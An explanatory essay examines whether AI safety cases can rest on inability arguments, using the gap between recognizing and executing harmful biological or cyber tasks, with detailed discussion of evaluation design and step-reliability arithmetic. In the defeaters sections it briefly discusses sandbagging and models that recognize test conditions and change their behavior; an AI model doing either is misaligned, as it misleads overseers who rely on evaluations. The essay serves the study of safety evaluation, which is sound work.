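# Can safety cases rest on a gap between recognizing and executing harmful tasks?

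## What a safety case is and how it argues from inability

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and one of the cheaper tests is a quiz. Most of these models are language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and then produce text of their own, including answers to questions. For biological weapons, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a set of questions on weapons development with a pass mark of 50 percent. A model that fails such a quiz is probably little help to a terrorist, but one that passes is harder to judge, because it may pick the right answer about a laboratory procedure and still be unable to get anyone through the experiment, which also takes manual skill and the ability to notice what has gone wrong. Can its developer argue that the model is safe because of that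 difference?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. A developer typically writes one before a big decision, such as whether to release a model. Someone else reviews it before it goes to the decision-maker, for example a board of directors or a regulator.

### From nuclear plants to AI models

Safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) connects their rise with a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly meant following specific product design rules. The accidents made people doubt that following rules gave manufacturers enough reason to think through how their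 own systems might fail. Under a safety case, a system counts as unsafe until its developer has made a convincing argument that it is safe. Aviation, rail, defense and the makers of self-driving cars have since taken up the practice.

Safety cases are widely used, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners believe they do. Critics have long complained that a good safety case is very hard to write and hard to review, so a bad one can give false comfort.

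Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and sketch what each might look like for an AI model. Their example objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills a thousand people or more below one in ten million. Their example scope covers a model that anyone with a free online account can use. It allows for one year of improvement in how people prompt and equip the model, after which the developer has to write a new case.

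Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. One common notation, Claims Arguments Evidence, has three kinds of element. A claim is a statement about the world, such as that a model cannot help attackers. Evidence is a test result, an expert's opinion or a record of how the developer worked. An argument is the stated reason why lower claims, or the evidence, support the claim above them. Claims near the top of the diagram are too broad to check directly, so the writer breaks them down until each of the lowest can be checked against a piece of evidence. A safety case therefore needs a written explanation of why the test scores bear on the harm, as well as the scores themselves.

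### Arguing that a model cannot do it

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer might make into four types. An inability argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. A control argument is that measures such as monitoring or restricted access would prevent the model from causing one. A trustworthiness argument is that the model reliably behaves as intended, even though it could cause great harm. A deference argument relies on the judgment of other AI systems, once those systems are at least as credible as human experts. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four in that order as models become more capable.

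Only the inability argument concerns a gap between knowing and doing, and inability is harder to show than ability. A tester can show that a model has a dangerous ability with one convincing demonstration, but showing that it lacks the ability means ruling out that a better attempt would have succeeded. Nobody can run the real test either, since it would mean trying to build a weapon or attack a power grid, so developers use proxy tasks that stand in for the real harmful activity. Clymer and colleagues require these tasks to be chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the harmful plan.

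A model that fails a quiz of basic questions about a field probably cannot guide someone through advanced work in it. If the model passes, the quiz no longer supports a claim of inability, though it does not show that the model can guide the work. The developer then needs a harder proxy task, or a reason to think that the harm requires something the quiz did not measure.

A model's score also depends on how hard the testers try to bring out its full ability. This effort is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, extra training, tools or larger budgets. Testers might fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples or rewards. For example, they could perform a task themselves and train the model on the record. They might also build a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it plan, call tools, keep notes and retry. A model that works through a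 task this way, without a person directing each action, is usually called an agent. The same model can fail a task in a chat window and succeed at it as an agent, so a low score is evidence of inability only when accompanied by an account of what the testers tried.

Clymer and colleagues accept that testers will never find the best possible scaffold, so they propose a margin of safety. The developer also tests easier versions of the dangerous task and shows that the model fails even at versions far easier than the one that would matter. They rate inability arguments as strong when this margin is wide, but as poorly suited to very capable systems, because a model able to automate half of the world's cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

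### The cyber template, step by step

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed worked example of an inability argument. The paper, a collaboration between the Centre for the Governance of AI and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute, provides a template about cyberattacks for a developer to fill in.

The safety case's top-level objective is that the deployed model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues do not quantify "unacceptable" because they think tying test scores to a numerical threshold would suggest more rigor than the field has. This position is in tension with the one-in-ten-million figure in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which was published a month earlier and shares two co-authors.

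Next the developer writes risk models, each of which names an actor, a harm vector (the means of doing damage) and a target. In the template's running example, the actor is a technical non-expert, the harm vector is finding and exploiting software flaws, and the target is critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the AI model gives this person no uplift. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with ordinary resources such as the internet. Here, "no uplift" means that the model does not raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" or higher. The developer doesn't need to work through every conceivable attack but should cover at least the easiest ones, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

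The risk model then has to be turned into tests. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must retrieve a string of characters hidden in a target system. A computer can mark these by checking for the string. One suite of challenges tests the discovery of flaws, with tasks such as naming the file that contains a weakness and then the faulty code inside it. A separate suite tests exploitation, where the solver needs a working exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to do something the software's owner forbids. These discovery tasks require a model to identify a flaw, while exploitation tasks require it to use one.

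Each suite has its own performance threshold. To set it, evaluators need to know how a non-expert and an apprentice would do with only internet search. In their template, Goemans and colleagues call the proxy tasks adequate if a model's failure to clear the threshold "in either task suite" implies that the risk model is of no concern. This matters for any argument from a gap because, read literally, it means a model could be very good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them, and still be judged unable. That is reasonable if the attacker must do both and has no other source of help, but Goemans and colleagues do not argue the point at length.

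In an evaluation, the model can attempt the tasks alone or with a person supervising and giving hints, or people can attempt them, some with the model and some without. The human uplift experiment, which compares people with and without the model, comes closest to the stated risk, but it is expensive, and volunteers may lack a real attacker's determination. Automated tests cover a different danger, that someone with technical skill could build an agent that performs better than they would by chatting with the model.

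The lowest level of the argument concerns the test results. The first claim is only that the model scored below the threshold on these tasks in this setting, and the evidence is the score, preferably with an independent review. The second claim is that the testers did not under-elicit the model. The effort this takes depends on the attacker being considered. Modest effort may be enough for an unsophisticated attacker, but for a capable one, Goemans and colleagues call for tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, with repeated rounds of improvement until further work brings little gain.

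### The two inferences that hold it together

Nearly every link in this chain is either a decomposition or a substitution. Decomposition splits a broad claim into parts. For example, a developer might break cyber risk into a list of risk models and argue that each is acceptable, which requires a side-claim that the list is complete. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing. For example, "the model is poor at discovering flaws" becomes "the model fails the discovery suite", which requires a side-claim that the suite and the test conditions represent the real activity.

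A decomposition fails if its list of risks is incomplete. Even with a complete list, a substitution can fail because the test is easier or harder than the real task in a way that matters. The laboratory quiz is a rather bold substitution, since it uses answering questions as a proxy for helping a person do physical work.

Goemans and colleagues assume some side-claims without arguing for them. The assumption that every attack is either conventional or novel is harmless, because the words are opposites. But they also assume that a test can miss an ability in only two ways, through insufficient effort by the testers or through deliberate underperformance by the model (known as sandbagging), and other ways are logically possible.

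The branch for novel attacks is also odd because it is part of an argument from inability, yet its evidence has no bearing on what the model can do. Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so the evidence consists of commitments to notice trouble and react, namely monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case and a plan for taking the model offline quickly. Feakins and colleagues criticize the form of this part of the case because the evidence attaches directly to the claim, with no argument in between. They also criticize AI safety cases more broadly. They write that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions taken throughout its development, with tests as one step among many, whereas AI developers tend to test the finished model and call it safe when they find nothing wrong. This criticism applies especially to an inability argument, since finding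 nothing is its main evidence.

### Defeaters

A good safety case lists its defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. This shows reviewers which claims to question and developers which ones need more work.

Goemans and colleagues attach defeaters at several levels of the template. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model happens to do badly, and a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product even when its emergency plan calls for it. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, and a hostile state may have better training data than the evaluators, so its fine-tuning would bring out more of the model's abilities. A technical defeater applies directly to separate test suites. Abilities can interact, so scores within or between suites may not represent what the model can do when it combines those abilities.

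Goemans and colleagues suggest working with the government to address secret methods of attack. They suggest outside validation or adherence to a task standard to address the choice of tasks and the interaction of abilities. If a hostile state has better training data, they propose a conservative threshold, low enough that some hidden ability would not matter. They offer no remedy for a company's reluctance to withdraw its product, but say a full case would have to include one.

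In 2024 they thought the models of the day were "very unlikely" to be capable of sandbagging, but it has since become a more serious defeater. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters for an example safety case. One is that a model might recognize test conditions and adjust its behavior. The table marks this as unresolved, rates it high for the part of the case that argues from inability, and treats it as inapplicable to the parts that argue from control. Another is that an AI system may use strategies no human would, so that comparing it with human skill levels understates the risk. According to the paper, many such defeaters would be fatal to a case that relied on inability alone but less damaging to one that also relied on safeguards.

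### Who uses safety cases now

The British government's AI Security Institute, formerly called the AI Safety Institute, announced a program of work on safety cases in August 2024. In *Safety Cases*, the institute's researchers Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases can support the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made around the Seoul summit that year. Google DeepMind and Anthropic refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for handling dangerous abilities.

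OpenAI adopted safety cases later and in part. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run using reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), its main requirement is that a model must pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before it moves from research to use by staff and from there to the public. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may halt training or withhold the release. During research, the company relies mainly on isolating and monitoring its models, which is control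 in Clymer and colleagues' terms.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that its Astra model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without step-by-step human guidance. A safety case covering the model's cyberattack capabilities would therefore need an argument other than inability, because no developer could fill in the 2024 template for Astra and reach the intended conclusion.

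The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a short companion to the template, warned in 2024 that confidence in inability should fall as test results approach a danger threshold, well before they cross it. Near the threshold, doubts about whether the tasks are realistic, or whether the threshold is in the right place, start to determine whether the argument holds. The institute expected developers to turn to safeguards at that point but to keep using inability in parts of their arguments. For example, a developer that relies on safeguards against misuse by people still has to argue that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

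## What recognizing, verifying and executing mean, and how to measure a gap between them

To argue that a model knows about an attack but cannot carry it out, a developer has to define "knowing" and "carrying out." Tests of dangerous abilities measure at least three different things under those two names.

Recognition means identifying a correct, dangerous or flawed item when shown it. A tester might show a model four pieces of code and ask which one has a security flaw. Verification means judging whether an attempted solution works, by inspection or by running a test. Execution means producing the outcome itself, in a computer system, a laboratory or a person's mind. A gap is a difference between two of these abilities in one model, measured on matched tasks.

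People usually expect recognizing and checking to be easier than doing. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three versions of this asymmetry. With facts, picking a name from a list is easier than recalling it. With computational problems, such as a sudoku, checking a solution often takes much less work than finding one. With aesthetic work, someone can admire Shakespeare without being able to write like him. A biology quiz mostly involves the factual version and an exploit the computational one, while a persuasive speech is probably closest to the aesthetic one. A gap in one field is therefore weak evidence of a gap in another. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a narrower "generation-verification gap" as how much a model's answers improve when it filters them by its own judgment.

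A model could also be better at producing work than at judging it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, both at writing answers and at selecting them from a list. On 10 of the 13, at least one of the models did better than people at writing but worse than people at selecting. This casts doubt on the assumption that anything able to produce good work must be at least as able to judge it. It doesn't prove that the models wrote better than they selected, since the comparison is with people.

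### Cases that strain the definitions

Finding an unknown flaw in a large codebase is search, which draws on both recognition and verification. The answer is just a location, as it might be in a recognition task, but the model hasn't been shown the flaw, so it has to decide where to look and check its suspicions. Suppose a model correctly flags a flawed function 95% of the time and wrongly flags a sound one 2% of the time, which would be an excellent score on a recognition test. In a codebase with 10,000 functions and one flaw, it would raise about 200 false alarms. The discovery tasks in the template by Goemans and colleagues are closer to search than to recognition.

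Writing a laboratory protocol is harder than choosing the correct one from a list, because the model has to produce every step. But execution also requires getting the result in the laboratory, and a correct protocol can fail there if the person following it lacks tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice and is hard to write down. Similarly, writing an argument is persuasion only if it changes somebody's mind. Some developers use tests that are even further from laboratory work than protocol writing. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's risk report on a coding model, includes 300 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that would support complex laboratory work with biological agents.

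Running an exploit to see whether it works is verification by execution. If someone else wrote the exploit, a successful run shows only that the model can operate the testing tools, but if the model wrote it, the run counts as both verifying and executing the task. A test report should therefore state who wrote the exploit. It should also state whether the model was allowed to run it, because a model that can run code doesn't need to be good at judging code by reading it. A model has no comparable shortcut in biology, where a check may take days of physical work.

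### Recognizing harm, and refusing

A model can also recognize that a request is harmful, which is different from recognizing a flaw or a correct protocol. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) fitted a simple statistical readout to a model's internal activity just before the model began its answer. Given only harmful prompts, the readout distinguished ten categories of harm with an average score of 0.937, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This information could help a model refuse, but it doesn't directly show whether the model could do what the user asked. A model might be unable to write working code for a request it correctly classifies as cybercrime, or it might write working code without recognizing the harm.

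Willingness causes more trouble in practice, because a refusal and a failure can get the same score. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports an experiment that made a model refuse harmless requests by altering its internal activity. When asked about the benefits of yoga, the altered model replied that it was "unable to provide information". The alteration had caused the refusal, so the word "unable" was not evidence about the model's abilities.

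Refusals can make a gap appear where none exists. A safety-trained model may answer a multiple-choice question about a dangerous procedure because it looks like an exam question, then decline to carry the procedure out. If testers count refusals as failures, the model will seem able to recognize the procedure but unable to execute it. But an inability argument is supposed to hold even without safeguards. Testers therefore need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or at least separate counts of refusals and failed attempts.

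A model may also be willing and able to do a task but not use its ability by default. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) gave models science questions that contained mistakes. The models could often spot the mistake when asked directly whether there was one, but frequently failed to do so when asked only for a solution. Hints in the prompt removed much of this difference, so low scores on the solving task were partly due to poor elicitation.

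### What a fair comparison holds equal

Suppose a model gets 70% on a four-option quiz about a procedure and completes the procedure in 30% of attempts. The difference of 40 percentage points has no clear meaning, even if both tests are good.

Guessing inflates the quiz score. A model that knows nothing gets about 25% on four-option questions, while its chance of completing a long task by luck is close to zero. The usual correction subtracts the chance score and divides by the difference between a perfect score and chance, so 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 60%. Verification scores also need correcting, because if 90% of the candidate solutions are sound, a model that approves all of them is right 90% of the time. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score a model could get by always giving the more common verdict.

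Chance may be too low a baseline, because the options themselves can give the answer away. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to choose answers on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam covering many subjects, without seeing the questions. It got 41% right, against 10% for chance. A model that sees the questions may not use such shortcuts, so we can't simply subtract the 41% from its score. The problem also affects safety tests such as WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice set used as a proxy for hazardous biological knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), three models all answered the same 405 of its 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question text. If each had guessed independently among the four options, all three would have been right on about 20.

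The difficulty of the wrong options matters just as much. In one summarization task in *The Generative AI Paradox*, GPT-4 chose the right summary every time when the alternatives were obviously off-topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. A tester could therefore widen or narrow the measured gap by rewriting the wrong answers.

Both tests should use the same items, because otherwise a gap could arise simply from one set being harder. *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had been pruned, or shrunk by deleting some of their internal connections. It kept only questions that the original model had answered correctly both in open form and as multiple choice, then put them to the pruned model in both forms. For 12% of these questions in English and 39% in Swahili, the pruned model could still select the right answer but could no longer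 produce it.

Effort, including the number of attempts, should also be the same. Wen and colleagues found that pruning cut accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model gave its single most likely answer. When they drew ten answers to each question, the share of questions with at least one correct answer fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Much of the loss therefore depended on allowing one attempt, though someone with ten answers still has to verify which one is correct.

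*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes counting a task as within a model's ability only when its chance of success exceeds a set level under a fixed computing budget. This separates reliable success from luck, which is sensible for research on reasoning, but an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is about 99%. That is alarming if an attempt costs a few cents and nobody notices the failures, but much less so if each attempt takes a month in a laboratory.

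Finally, the two tests should give the model the same information. A recognition question supplies the correct answer and context that the model would otherwise have to find. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, has a useful design. It measures performance on a step when the model is given correct results from earlier steps, no results, or false ones. If a model does well only when given correct earlier results, its weakness lies in those earlier steps.

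### Ten steps in a row

Even with all these corrections, the quiz score and the completion rate are in different units. The quiz score is an average over separate questions, but a run counts as a completed task only if every necessary step succeeds.

If a task has ten steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* regardless of what happened before, and one failed step ruins the task, then the chance of completing it is *p*¹⁰. The last column of the table keeps these assumptions, except that the model notices every failed step and retries it once, with the same chance of success.

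| Chance that a step succeeds | All ten succeed, no retries | All ten succeed, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 66% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 98% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 99.9% |

Without retries, raising step reliability from 0.80 to 0.90 triples the completion rate. Someone who tracks only completed tasks would see the ability to execute them appear rather suddenly between one model and the next, though the newer model had only become somewhat more reliable at everything. Some exploit tests give credit for intermediate milestones, which makes the gradual change easier to see.

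Suppose the model has a 0.90 probability of recognizing the right step and the same probability of performing it. It scores 90% on the quiz but completes only 35% of the ten-step tasks. This 55-point gap arises because completing a task requires ten correct steps in a row, while each quiz question tests only one. If the tester required ten correct quiz answers in a row, the quiz score would also be 35%. A large gap between a quiz score and a completion rate therefore need not mean that recognition and execution are separate abilities. The tester should measure how far the completion rate falls below the rate expected from the step scores. A completion rate of 10% here, instead of 35%, would suggest that the full task requires something the separate steps do not, such as planning or keeping track of earlier results.

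The same arithmetic makes small differences in per-step reliability important when reliability is already close to 100%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a model with per-step reliability *p* can complete roughly ln(*s*) / ln(*p*) steps with probability *s*. For an even chance of success, a reliability of 0.90 allows about 7 steps, 0.99 allows 69 and 0.999 allows 693. If two models both score about 99% on a short quiz, a tester can't tell from the scores which can complete 69 steps and which can complete 693.

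### How agents depart from the formula

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models execute long tasks that require no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, told them which words to look up, and had them keep a running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of those that answered without reasoning first, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns.

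Its individual steps also became less accurate as the run went on, so the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of errors. Models made more errors when their own history contained more of them. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not. In a separate test, which required at least 80% accuracy in a single response, GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. Both are 2025 models, and the difference between them suggests that a weakness in execution can disappear quickly.

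Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested the formula on nine older or smaller models. In one task, the model had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting each link to learn the next. Seven of the nine always succeeded with two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with sixteen. Across all tasks, a *p*-to-the-*n* curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet within long runs, average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third, so a good fit to the curve does not establish that each step is equally reliable.

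Researchers have also disputed whether agents fail at a constant rate on longer, more realistic tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Doubling a task's length would then square the success rate. The data came from the evaluation organization METR, whose *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the tasks models complete 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those they complete half the time. With a constant failure rate, they would be about three times shorter. After a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, Ord withdrew the proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and concluded that the failure rate probably falls during a task.

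That conclusion may not hold either. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that such curves cannot show how the risk of failure changes within a task. If some tasks are easy and others hard, the successes on long tasks will come mostly from the easy ones. The average failure rate then seems to fall as tasks get longer, even if the rate within each task is constant.

Zhao also ran a more direct experiment with chains of arithmetic. A model got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step task. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the difference. Steps may therefore be harder inside a full task than when tested separately, so multiplying their separate success rates could overestimate success on the whole task.

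Steps are not independent, so multiplying their reliabilities can make the estimated success rate too high or too low. Suppose half of all runs are flawless and the other half have a step reliability of 0.80. The average step reliability is 0.90, which would give a 35% success rate over ten steps if steps were independent. The actual rate is 55%, because the mistakes are concentrated in half the runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports similar clustering in 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and scientific data analysis, where a wrong step made the next step roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong.

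Recovery is the other big departure from the formula. As the table's last column shows, a single retry per step would raise completion from 11% to 66% at a step reliability of 0.80. If the model noticed only half of its failed steps, the figure would be 28%. Verification therefore helps execution succeed, at least where a mistake can be undone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar calculation for a run of 100 steps in which errors can become permanent. With its illustrative numbers, raising an agent's chance of recovering at each step from 0 to 0.25 lifts its chance of avoiding permanent failure from about 0.1 to about 0.6.

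In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents solved the task after a first mistake in only 30.5% of cases, and in 38.5% they never detected the error. Noticing a mistake also did not always go together with fixing it. Software-engineering agents often recovered from mistakes they had overlooked, because feedback from the environment exposed what their own reasoning had missed. Computer-use agents tended to notice that something was wrong but stay stuck. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that in 72% of them the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it.

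Some kinds of verification by inspection are harder than others. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to review records of agent runs. Judging whether a run had failed was easier than finding where it first went wrong. The best model found the first error in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. A model could therefore score well at judging whether an attempt failed and still be unable to find the step it needs to fix.

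## The argument from a gap, premise by premise

People use a gap between recognition and execution to argue for safety in two ways. One argument is that a model knows how to do harm but can't do it, so it is safe to release. The other is that spotting harm is easier than doing it, so security teams and the filters that screen a model's conversations will stay ahead of attackers.

### Knowing without being able to do

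OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), a safety report on a model trained to reason before answering, contains an early example of the first argument. Biology experts compared o1's answers about laboratory work with answers from other experts and judged o1's more accurate 75% of the time. OpenAI still concluded that o1 did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because doing so takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace."

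Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 makes a narrower argument. It treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones, where several weaknesses limit how well it can substitute for scarce human expertise.

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The harm requires execution.
2. The model fails at execution, and the failure is real, not an artefact of the test.
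3. The failure survives the strongest realistic elicitation.
4. No person, tool or other model supplies what is missing.
5. All this stays true for as long as anyone relies on the safety case.

The argument needs all five premises. A reviewer who thinks each one is 90% likely and independent of the others should be only 59% confident that they are all true.

### Spotting harm before attackers can do it

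The second argument is most common in cybersecurity. An Anthropic model found many flaws in the Firefox browser but could rarely exploit them. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that this "gives defenders the advantage." Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, made a stronger claim about a later model, writing that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively," according to the news report *Mozilla*.

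This argument has three premises, lettered here to keep them apart from the other five:

- A. Defenders have access to models comparable to the ones attackers use.
- B. Defenders act on what they spot.
- C. Attackers do not catch up first.

This argument could succeed even if the model could carry out some attacks, provided that defenders usually acted first, so it is not an inability argument.

### What a high recognition score adds

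Recognition does not appear in premises 1 to 5. If the harm requires execution and the model can't execute, with or without help, the conclusion follows whether the model gets 20% or 95% on a recognition quiz. A developer who has shown the inability directly does not strengthen the safety case by adding that the model did well at recognition.

The high score may even count against the developer's claim that the model can't do the task. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, ask whether each piece of evidence is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A high quiz score is usually less likely from a model that can't do the task than from one that can.

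Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of models that can do a task pass the recognition quiz about it, and so do 40% of models that can't. A reviewer has seen the execution tests and is 90% sure that a new model can't do the task. That confidence should fall to about 79% if the model passes the quiz and rise to about 99% if it fails. Barrett and colleagues avoid publishing figures like these because the inputs are so subjective, but the direction of each change doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

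If the execution test were conclusive, the reviewer would already be certain about what the model can do now, and the quiz would not change that assessment. The quiz could still matter for premise 5, because a model that already picks out the right steps may lack only reliability or tools, and developers are working to provide both. OpenAI made a similar point about o1, writing that its ability to help experts plan "may provide a leading indicator of future developments." OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* reports that the company took a precautionary approach to a later product even though it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

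A high score shows that the model understood the subject and was willing to answer questions about it, which makes confusion a less likely explanation for its failure at execution. This gives the developer only weak support for premise 2, because a model may answer a quiz and then refuse the task itself.

### What the gap is for

Even if the gap doesn't support a claim of inability, it may still protect that claim from an objection. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sorts such objections, called defeaters, into three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, an undermining one challenges the evidence for the claim, and an undercutting one challenges the inference from evidence to claim. An alarming quiz score is a rebutting defeater for an inability claim. The developer can undercut it by arguing that the score doesn't justify inferring that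 the model can do the task.

Such scores are common. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every tested model beat the 80th-percentile PhD-level expert's score of 63% on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge about biological threats, though none beat the expert consensus score of 80%. Anyone arguing that these models can't help a novice has to show why these results don't count against that claim. Doing so removes an objection but adds no support to the safety case, which still rests on the results of the execution tests.

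Some execution tests are still necessary, though, because quizzes alone measure only the recognition side of the gap. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* makes essentially this complaint about o1-preview, the predecessor of o1 (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). OpenAI was developing a hands-on laboratory test but released the model before finishing it, and cited three multiple-choice tests instead.

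The post argues that a proxy test supports the claim that a model cannot help a novice only if the test is clearly easier than giving that help and the model clearly fails it. On a test of correcting faulty laboratory protocols, o1-preview scored 81%, while experts using Google had scored about 79%. On a test of tacit knowledge it scored about 69%, and OpenAI gave no expert score for comparison. It did clearly worse than experts only on a test about copying and combining DNA, where it scored 39%, experts scored 60%, and guessing would give 20%. But those questions may be harder than some of the work a novice would need help with, so failing them is weaker evidence that the model could not help.

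The defenders' argument depends on recognition, because defenders would gain little from a model that couldn't spot flaws. But attackers can use the same ability. Someone who already knows how to write exploits may need only a list of flaws, so premise 4 becomes harder to defend as a model gets better at finding them. A developer who uses both arguments for one model has to address this tension.

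### The reply from different inputs

The best reply for the first argument is that recognition and execution may depend on different inputs. A quiz takes knowledge, while laboratory work also takes hands, time and feedback from experiments. Scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) rely on sight, touch and even smell to judge problems on the spot. One said that if you drop a pipette, you have to put down what you are holding, replace the contaminated pipette and perhaps change your gloves. If execution depends mostly on these other inputs, a model could improve at quizzes for years without getting closer to doing laboratory work.

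In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) put the idea in mathematical form by modeling a biological attack as a chain of stages that must all succeed. Information is the main barrier at the planning stage, while most later barriers are physical or involve tacit knowledge. If the later stages together succeed one time in a thousand, perfect information can't raise the whole attack's chance of success above that.

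Although this cap is reassuring, better information can still increase the risk. If a model raises the chance of getting the planning right from 20% to 100%, the chance of the whole attack succeeding rises from 0.02% to 0.1%. Anterola and colleagues define risk as the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success, so the risk also rises fivefold, even though the physical barriers haven't changed.

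In the earlier numerical example, the reply amounts to the claim that models pass the quiz about equally often whether or not they can do the task. The high score would then be almost no evidence against inability, but it wouldn't be evidence for inability either.

The reply also fits some fields better than others. Software gives a model quick feedback, and Ben Asher and colleagues found that Claude works best when it can check its work with another tool. In biology the inputs are harder to bring together, though perhaps not permanently. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models can already provide some kinds of tacit knowledge and help troubleshoot over live video. Anterola and colleagues expect laboratory automation to turn some physical barriers into informational ones, so they treat the protection from physical bottlenecks as an assumption that holds for a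 limited time and needs monitoring.

### What would refute the first argument

A single case of the harm occurring without the supposedly necessary ability would refute premise 1. Barrett and colleagues looked for such cases to test Google DeepMind's argument that an AI system would need top human-level stealth to cause severe harm. They found the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers, and a faulty software deployment in 2012 that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Neither involved stealth. For an argument from a gap, the equivalent would be an attacker who did all the practical work and needed the model only to pick the right option from several. Clymer and colleagues therefore require testers to be about as good as users and the model at thinking of ways to cause harm.

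Premise 2 fails if the model succeeds once testers repair a fault in the test. When METR tested o1, it judged that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, for example because the model misused its tools. Execution tests can also be unrealistic. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone. The simulator itself might cause a failure, and a model that completes the simulated workflow might still be unable to do the work in a real laboratory.

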